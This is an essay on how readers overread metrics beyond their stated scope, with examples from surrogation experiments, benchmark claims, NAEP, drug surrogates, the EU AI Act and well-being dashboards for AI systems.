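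**Example – two games with almost the same advantage**

| Source of the advantage | Program's score | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pieces | 4.34 | 4 |
| Better position | 4.36 | 0 |

An experienced player should bet about the same on both games. If she bets an average of 70 on games like the one with extra pieces and 50 on games like the one with a better position, her bias towards the material count is 20. (The bets are invented.)

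The players bet for themselves, then for a boss, then for themselves again. The boss divided a bonus among four players after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards. Every player explained each bet in a few sentences. In one group the boss read these explanations, and in the other the players knew that the boss would not.

Players whose explanations went unread started to favour games with extra pieces when they bet for the boss. They still favoured those games when they bet for themselves and no longer had anyone to impress. Players whose boss read the explanations kept betting much as they had at the start.

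These experienced players presumably knew that material is not everything, so knowing the metric's limits did not protect them. Nor did writing about their reasons, since both groups did that. The groups differed in whether the person who awarded the bonus would read what they wrote. The explanations did not have to be checkable, since *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) describes them as unverifiable.

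It is less certain that the players came to believe in the material count. They may have kept betting the same way out of habit or to seem consistent, and the bets alone are not enough to tell these motives from a changed belief. Either way, a scope statement is more likely to influence a product team if the people who set its bonuses read it and accept "we stopped at the tested limit" as a good reason for a lower number.

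Other experiments point to further remedies. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. In an experiment by Kelly Wang, Linda Chang and Mandy Cheng, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, letting managers revise their measures reduced surrogation, particularly when business conditions were changing quickly. The researchers' explanation is that having to ask whether a measure is still suitable reminds managers that it is only a measure.

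Managers might use this last remedy to revise a measure to suit themselves, so a dated changelog would again be useful. Developers could also ask the product team to propose what the metric leaves out and have someone else approve changes to the limits.

Some people exceed a metric's scope without being confused about what it measures. UNSW BusinessThink cites the American bank Wells Fargo as a famous example of surrogation. The bank wanted many accounts per customer, and its staff opened 3.5 million accounts without authorisation. Executives may have mistaken accounts for good customer relationships, but an employee who secretly opened an account surely knew that the customer hadn't benefited.

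Even so, some evidence suggests that professional habits can change. In the press-release trial, the share of draft releases on observational research with an explicit caveat had risen from under 10% in 2014 and 2015 to over 30% before the researchers suggested anything. But the offices had volunteered for the trial and may already have been changing their practice. Caveats also did not appear to reduce their coverage, so this was a weak test of whether people accept limits that hurt them.

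The fourth premise is therefore the least reliable of those about readers. It tends to fail when pay or reputation depends on the number, unless the people giving the rewards also consider its limits.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

In a recent case, a score had a carefully stated scope, and a company gained from a broader reading of it. The claims were about intelligence rather than welfare, but people similarly drew a much larger conclusion from a bounded score.

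ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A model receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal by playing. In September 2026, the organisation that runs it published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with standard software that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that lets it use OpenAI's own methods for preserving its earlier reasoning.

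In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize celebrated the result but wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It pointed out that the benchmark's games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It also recalled its statement at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

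The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI nonetheless "declared the AGI era" based on the 99.9%. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The words "on the benchmark" limit the claim, and anyone who shortens the quotation is likely to cut them.

The benchmark's name and purpose made the broader reading easier. The name includes "AGI", and ARC Prize describes the series as measuring the remaining gap between current AI and AGI. A reader who knows only this could reasonably take 99.9% to mean that the gap has almost closed.

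Some journalists kept to the scope. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) put the standard score first and explained what the higher one depended on. ARC Prize's disclaimer did not prevent OpenAI's claim, but it made the claim easier to contest, and The Next Web used it to do so. We can't tell from a single case how many other people would have announced AGI without the disclaimer.

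### Whether the system stays in the tested range

A reader may follow a scope statement correctly and still be misled because the system has changed. Suppose the video app's company raises the weight on minutes from 1 to 3 and forgets to revise its statement. A careful reader will conclude that more viewers judge their time well spent than under the old ranking, which was true at a weight of 1 but is false at 3.

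Upgrading a system can have the same effect as optimising it harder. Given a simple request to summarise the medical abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced broad conclusions in 34% of cases and the later ChatGPT-4o did so in 65%. A hospital that tested the older model and then switched to the newer one would have needed to test again. The rate did not rise with every new model, as ChatGPT-4.5's was 41%, lower than ChatGPT-4o's.

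Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that optimisation may explain part of the decline. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and raters may prefer confident, general answers over precise, qualified ones. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation. If it is right, training on ratings has worsened an unmeasured attribute, chatbots' faithfulness to the limits of a source. Scope statements depend on that faithfulness when people read them through a chatbot.

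The designers of a metric can also misjudge how scores will change as systems improve. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. With OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's statement about AGI did not depend on this forecast, but a statement that used the number of moves to distinguish humans from machines would have become false.

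The fifth premise therefore holds only if someone enforces the limits on optimisation pressure, repeats the tests after each important change, and withdraws the statement if the system no longer fits it.

### How far the evidence carries over

None of these experiments gave people a metric from an AI system and asked them whether anyone's life had improved. Their general findings probably apply to AI metrics, because journalists, customers and managers read those too. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over.

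The press-release trial is probably too optimistic a guide to company announcements. Its press offices had agreed to take part, and most worked for universities, journals or research funders. A company about to sell shares has more to lose from a caveat. The trial's caveats also concerned the difference between correlation and cause, which health journalists often meet, while "overall welfare" has no agreed definition they could check a claim against.

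Once participants in the drug trial understood the weakness of one drug, they could choose another that had been shown to reduce heart attacks. But someone who learns that minutes watched don't measure welfare usually has no welfare figure to use instead, so she may go back to minutes, much as officials used GDP because they had no other total. The trial also gave participants no reason to prefer the weaker drug, so it provides little evidence about a manager who benefits from the weaker measure.

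Accounting experiments come closer to conditions inside an AI company, where staff have targets and managers see summaries. But the experiments are short, and participants have much less at stake than people whose careers depend on a measure. Surrogation could be stronger after years of promotions based on one number than after an afternoon of betting on chess. On the other hand, real managers hear from customers and colleagues, who may remind them of what the measure leaves out.

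Researchers could test the central claim without much expense. They could tell people that viewing on the video app has risen by 10%, and randomly assign them to see no statement of limits, a sentence of limits within the claim, or the complete scope statement. Everyone would then say whether they thought viewers' lives had improved. If the effect were as large as in the drug trial, about 250 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a difference as small as 15% versus 10%, as with the caveats in news stories, each group would need about 700.

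Researchers would also need to test people who have something to gain from overstating the result. Participants could summarize the result for an investor, with half of them offered a bonus if the investor was impressed. Comparing the summaries with the participants' private answers would show whether those who overstated the result had misunderstood its scope or understood and ignored it.

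## Enforced limits and wider measures

A scope statement only works if readers choose to follow it. The people in charge of a metric can also make some uses outside its scope impossible, illegal or difficult, or they can widen the measure so that a broad reading is less wrong.

### A test that gives no pupil a score

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), often called the nation's report card, tests samples of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 to show what groups of pupils know, such as all the fourth-graders in Ohio. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, runs it. According to NCES's *Select Participants*, the agency chooses schools at random, with larger schools more likely to be chosen, and then chooses pupils at random within each school. A typical sample for each state, subject and grade is about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools.

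Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, and different pupils answer different ones.

**Example – an average without individual scores**

A reading test has three equally long blocks of questions. A third of the pupils receive blocks A and B, a third B and C, and a third C and A. Across the sample, pupils get 70% of block A right, 60% of B and 35% of C, so the average for the whole test is 55%.

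Maya took A and B and got 65% right. Leo took B and C and got 50%. Maya's result is average for her questions, while Leo's is slightly above the 47.5% average for his. Statisticians could adjust for difficulty, but with so few questions, an estimate for one pupil would be very imprecise.

The National Center for Education Statistics never reports individuals' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The U.S. Code also prohibits federal officials from using the test to rank or evaluate individual pupils or teachers, or to reward or punish schools. A school therefore has little to gain by drilling its pupils for NAEP.

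Comparing NAEP with the states' own tests gives some idea of whether this has protected its results from distortion. States test nearly every pupil each year and use the results to hold schools to account. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared changes on the two kinds of test for the same state, grade and subject from 2009 to 2024. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The gap could come from teaching to the state test or from real progress on material that only the state test covers, and the comparison can't separate the two.

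### How people overread NAEP anyway

The legal limits do not bind governors, journalists or campaigners, who are free to draw what conclusions they like from state and city averages. Sawchuk (2013), in *When Bad Things Happen to Good NAEP Data*, collects examples of what one researcher calls "misnaepery":

- Supporters of Michelle Rhee, a former head of schools in Washington, DC, cited NAEP as evidence that her policies had raised achievement. A coalition opposed to such policies cited it as evidence that they had not.
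- A newspaper article claimed that the average Black or Hispanic pupil in grade 12 had the skills of a White pupil in grade 8, although NAEP's scales differ between grades.
- A property website combined NAEP with state test results to compare individual schools across the country, which NAEP can't support.

The dispute over Washington shows why causal claims are hard to prove. NAEP assesses different children in each round, so scores can rise because schools improved or because different families moved in.

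Chance is another explanation, particularly over short periods. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the reliability of a state's two-year change on NAEP is 0.45, so less than half of the variation between states in these changes is real. If the average state did not change and one state's score rose by 0.10 standard deviations, the best estimate of its true improvement would be only 0.045. A governor who credits the whole rise to a new reading law is probably mistaking a good deal of chance for improvement.

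The most persistent mistake is to read "Proficient", one of NAEP's achievement levels, as meaning grade level. About two-thirds of fourth-graders fall short of Proficient in reading, and campaigners often report that these children can't read at grade level. But the level requires competence with challenging material, and NCES notes beside its definitions that Proficient "does not signify meeting grade level expectations". Lesley, an advocate for public schools, complains in *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board* that several members of Congress nonetheless repeated the error at a committee meeting, and believes that much of the confusion is deliberate. Whatever the motive, anyone who hears "not proficient" without the note is likely to misunderstand it, so renaming the level would probably help more than repeating the note.

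NAEP's design has therefore protected pupils and teachers from misuse of the test much better than it has protected the public from misreading the results. NCES could reduce the misreading by publishing fewer results, but people would lose the only comparable data on the states. NAEP's governing board has decided to publish more. AERA's *Nation’s Report Card to Add New State-Level Assessments Under Expanded Schedule* (2026) reports that states will receive results in more subjects and grades from 2028, starting with civics in grade 8 and mathematics and reading in grade 12.

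Publishing a better comparison beside the raw one is a partial remedy. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, adjusts each state's scores for differences in pupils' backgrounds. This answers the objection that states teach different children, but it still can't show which policy caused a change.

### Accepting a proxy on condition of a later trial

Drug regulators sometimes approve a drug because it improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, provided that the company later tests whether the drug benefits patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of why the later test is needed.

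After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The CAST researchers gave patients the drugs and selected those whose extra beats became much less frequent. They randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug that had reduced their extra beats or to take a placebo.

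Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the surrogate in these patients but more than doubled their risk of death. Extra beats did predict death among untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it, and the drugs could cause more dangerous rhythms.

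The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still accepts surrogates, because waiting for survival data can deprive dying patients of a useful drug. It relies on them in two ways:

- For ordinary approval, it accepts surrogates that trials have already connected to patients' health. Blood pressure is one, because lowering it with several kinds of drug has prevented strokes.
- For accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, it accepts a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit in a serious illness. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

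Companies already selling a drug have little reason to hurry its confirmatory trial. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval, and makes it quicker to withdraw that approval.

In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published figures on how well the condition works for cancer drugs. They followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years.

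| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA converted it to ordinary approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 approvals (43%). This is fewer than the 29 conversions because the FDA often accepted a second surrogate as confirmation. Of 48 conversions in a larger group of approvals, 21 were based on how long patients lived before their cancer grew, and 19 on how long they lived overall. Some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit may well help patients, since a trial can miss a benefit or still be running. But a regulator that wants evidence of longer or better lives has to require that evidence explicitly in the conditions of approval.

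An AI company could apply the same method to a new recommender. It might release the system because viewers say the next day that their time was well spent, on condition that an independent team measures their sleep after six months. The company should also decide what happens if the sleep results never arrive. Returning to the old version by default gives the product team a reason to get the study done, whereas keeping the new one lets the team gain from every delay.

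### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act ties legal duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider (usually the developer) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its advertising as well as its instructions and technical documents, so a provider can't limit its liability by describing a narrow purpose in the manual while its sales staff promise a broad one.

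Most of the duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for recruiting staff, marking exams and deciding who receives public benefits. The provider of such a system must assess the risks of using it as intended and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure that accuracy. Organisations that use the system must follow them. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

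The Act also covers people who change a system's purpose.

**Example – a writing score becomes a hiring score**

A company sells software that scores how clearly a text is written, so that authors can improve their drafts. A recruitment agency starts using the scores to rank job applicants by their cover letters. The agency takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. It would have to assess the risks of using the scores this way and document how accurate the system is for ranking applicants.

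The software company normally has to give the agency the technical information it needs for this, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody should turn its software into a high-risk system. A written exclusion therefore has a legal effect even if the agency never reads it.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this law is in force. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of whether the duties keep systems within their purposes.

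Even when these rules apply, they will do little about a recommender that ranks entertainment, because such systems are not on the high-risk list. The rules regulate how people use a system, not what a journalist or investor concludes from its results.

### A dashboard beside GDP

The opposite approach is to widen the measure. If people will judge welfare from published numbers despite the caveats, statisticians can publish numbers that cover more aspects of welfare.

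The largest current attempt is at the United Nations, which asked 14 experts to propose measures to complement GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts, which people read side by side without adding them up.

| Part | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
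| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, life satisfaction |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people not in work or education, natural resources |

A dashboard can show a problem that is not visible in GDP. In the group's example, GDP per person in Northern America grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, but healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic.

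Countries can start using the indicators soon, because nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators onto its own statistics. But several of the figures come out two to four years late, while GDP comes out every quarter. A finance minister preparing next year's budget will therefore have recent figures for economic growth but may not have them for loneliness.

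The group also recommends stating what the dashboard leaves out. It accepts that its five foundational indicators give only a partial view, since no number can adequately represent torture or forced disappearances. But when it quotes Kuznets's warning about national income and welfare, it omits the qualification "as defined above", as several earlier writers had done.

### No headline number, several or one

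A dashboard does not show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. The experts therefore discussed adding a headline number that would combine several indicators, but could not agree on one. They recommended that others develop a few such numbers.

Governments are also divided. In September 2026 the UN circulated an Elements Paper that draws on more than 160 submissions from governments, researchers and other organisations. In its summary, the United Nations (2026) reports that some want no headline number, some want a few and some want a single index. Talks are scheduled to resume on 10 November 2026 and lead towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

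Supporters of a headline number argue that GDP became the standard measure because it is a single figure that people can remember and compare. United Nations University argues that broad sets of indicators tend to become secondary priorities that fail to steer decisions. People whom the experts consulted similarly warned that a complicated alternative could leave GDP as the default.

A dashboard also lets politicians pick out good news for a speech, even when nothing is really changing. If each of 31 independent indicators is equally likely to rise or fall each year, at least ten will improve in more than 98% of years.

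Opponents reply that nobody can combine the indicators without deciding how much each one matters. One of the experts' two suggestions shows how much can depend on this. It adjusts household income per person upwards in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level, and downwards in countries that are less equal. The experts leave the formula open, but it could be:

adjusted income = income × [(1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)]ˢ

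The Gini index measures inequality, and *s* is how strongly inequality affects the adjustment. With a reference Gini of 0.375, two invented countries compare as follows.

| | Income | Gini | Adjusted, *s* = 0.5 | Adjusted, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $20,000 | 0.30 | $21,166 | $22,400 |
| Country B | $23,000 | 0.45 | $21,576 | $20,240 |

Country B leads when *s* is 0.5, and country A leads when it is 1. Better statistics won't settle which value is right, because *s* represents how much people dislike inequality.

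The experts' second suggestion would also reduce a country's score for poor health, pollution or other problems. This requires an exchange rate between income and each of them. Researchers have estimated one for life expectancy by studying people's preferences, but not for many other things. Weighting everything equally, as the UN's Human Development Index does, is easy to explain but arbitrary. Deriving weights from statistical patterns in the data still involves a value judgement, but makes it harder to see.

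These objections make a weaker case against having a headline number than they seem to, because a minister who reads a dashboard and cuts the health budget to build roads has also weighed health against roads. A published formula at least lets people see the weights and argue about them. One compromise is to publish the headline figure under two or three sets of weights, always alongside its components. If country A leads under all of them, the dispute about weights doesn't matter for that comparison.

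### Well-being metrics for AI systems

Some researchers want to widen AI companies' measures in the same way. In Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Jonathan Stray proposes that companies start from established surveys of well-being, which ask, for example, how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole. Companies would choose a measure with the people affected and find a proxy for it that the system can influence and the company can collect. They would then judge the product team by this proxy, perhaps add it to the system's objective, and keep checking whether it was still suitable.

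His main example is Facebook, which announced in January 2018 that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company got from well-being to a number in three steps:

1. Research suggested that people feel better when they use social media to interact with friends than when they passively scroll.
2. Facebook asked panels of users which interactions were meaningful to them.
3. It trained a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts partly by the predictions.

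Each step could fail separately. Facebook surveyed users to obtain its training data, but did not ask them whether it was measuring the right thing. It also never published an evaluation of the effect on well-being, which Stray considers the project's biggest weakness. It did report that a related change to its video service had cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That shows the company was willing to give up some engagement, but it doesn't show whether anyone felt better.

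In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported how Facebook had scored interactions, based on internal documents. A like earned one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. An argument between strangers could therefore raise the score for "meaningful" interactions, as could a conversation between friends. Facebook's own researchers had warned that this rewarded outrage, since angry posts attract long comments. A Facebook executive told the newspaper that people will exploit any such formula in some ways and that the company had a team to deal with this.

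A critic of Stray's article objected less to its contents than to its title, which seems to imply that choosing the right metrics is enough to align an AI system with human values. Stray agreed that the right metrics are nowhere near sufficient and that the title might be an overstatement. He makes the more modest argument for using metrics that companies already optimise systems that affect millions of people, and refusing to measure the effects won't make those systems safer.

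### Flourishing as an objective

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further. They divide human flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine the six into one number, *F*, using weights that add up to 1. They then define the return on flourishing as the change in *F* divided by the resources spent. Finally, they propose a new objective for AI systems:

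*R* = α*Π* + β*F*

Here *Π* is what the system currently optimizes, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 in a future economy where AI has made most goods abundant, making flourishing the dominant objective.

This has the usual weakness of a combined score, which is that gains in some dimensions can offset losses in others. Suppose all six weights are equal, and a chatbot raises five dimensions by 2 points each but lowers relational well-being by 6 because people stop seeing their friends. *F* still rises by about 0.7, and a system trained on *R* would earn more reward for producing this result.

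Ruan and colleagues recognise the problem and add five conditions. An organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if:

- the return on flourishing is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise
- no important dimension falls below a limit agreed in advance
- no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss
- the result holds under different weights, measures and periods
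- no feasible alternative does better.

They illustrate this with an invented company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but staff lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the conditions, the company would have to redesign the jobs before going further.

The conditions are more useful than the formula, because people can check them without agreeing on exact weights. They also work best outside the objective, as guardrails. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are uncalibrated, that nobody has tested the framework in a field trial, and that it is not "a ready-made universal reward function". These caveats are hard to reconcile with their opening claim that flourishing should become a governing objective for AI systems.

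Their plan to track flourishing quickly also brings back proxies. It would supplement surveys, which are slow and expensive, with data such as sickness absence and use of support services. They point out that greater use of these services could mean that people are in worse health or that help is easier to get. A system could raise *F* by discouraging people from reporting sick.

### What a longer list still misses

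The earlier recommender model shows how much adding one attribute to a proxy helps. Raising only revenue and engagement quality reduced true utility from 18 to about 14.1. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, the recommender raises each of the three to about 5.8 and drives community well-being to zero. True utility ends at about 17.3, much higher than 14.1 but still below the 18 from leaving the system alone.

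A longer list can still miss whatever is hardest to measure, as Neth observed about sets of proxies. Sixty questions about an app can also miss its effect on people who don't use it, because nobody asks those people.

A wider measure does less harm when people only monitor it. No machine sacrifices every unmeasured good to raise a score on the UN dashboard, and voters will still complain if a government neglects something outside the 31 indicators. The indicators can also change. Britain, which tracks 59 indicators of well-being, gave more attention to inequality after the pandemic exposed gaps in pay and unpaid care. Some of this protection will disappear once ministers' careers depend on a headline index.

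An index's name can also encourage people to read it as a measure of overall welfare. When a newspaper treats GDP as welfare, a critic can reply that production is not the same thing. That reply is harder to make when the index is called "well-being" or "flourishing", because "flourishing rose by 2%" accurately reports the index but can also be read as a much larger claim about people's lives. The history of earlier measures suggests that names matter less than money or the lack of alternatives, and nobody seems to have tested whether people overread a welfare index more than a narrow one. A welfare index may also deserve some of the extra trust because it covers more. Still, a plain title such as "six-survey index" would do no harm and would give readers a reason to ask what the surveys contain.

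### Choosing between them

The choice depends on who might misuse the metric and on whether a machine will raise it.

| Situation | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| A named misuse could harm individuals, and someone controls the data or the product | Make the misuse impossible or illegal |
| People will be able to measure the target later, but waiting has a high cost | Release on condition of a later trial, with withdrawal as the default |
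| A government or company must weigh several goals that conflict | A dashboard that people discuss and revise |
| One narrow number already dominates public debate | A few headline numbers beside it, published with their parts |
| A system will raise the number automatically | A narrow objective with a tested limit, and well-being measures as guardrails |

The video app's company could combine these. It might write 30 questions about sleep, friendships and mood, and have an independent team ask each person in a random sample of viewers three of them. As with NAEP, the team would publish averages for large groups and keep no score for any individual. The averages could show that teenagers were sleeping worse, but the recommender could not learn which videos made a particular viewer give better answers. Managers could still choose the version of the app with the highest average, so the team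 would need to keep some questions secret from them.
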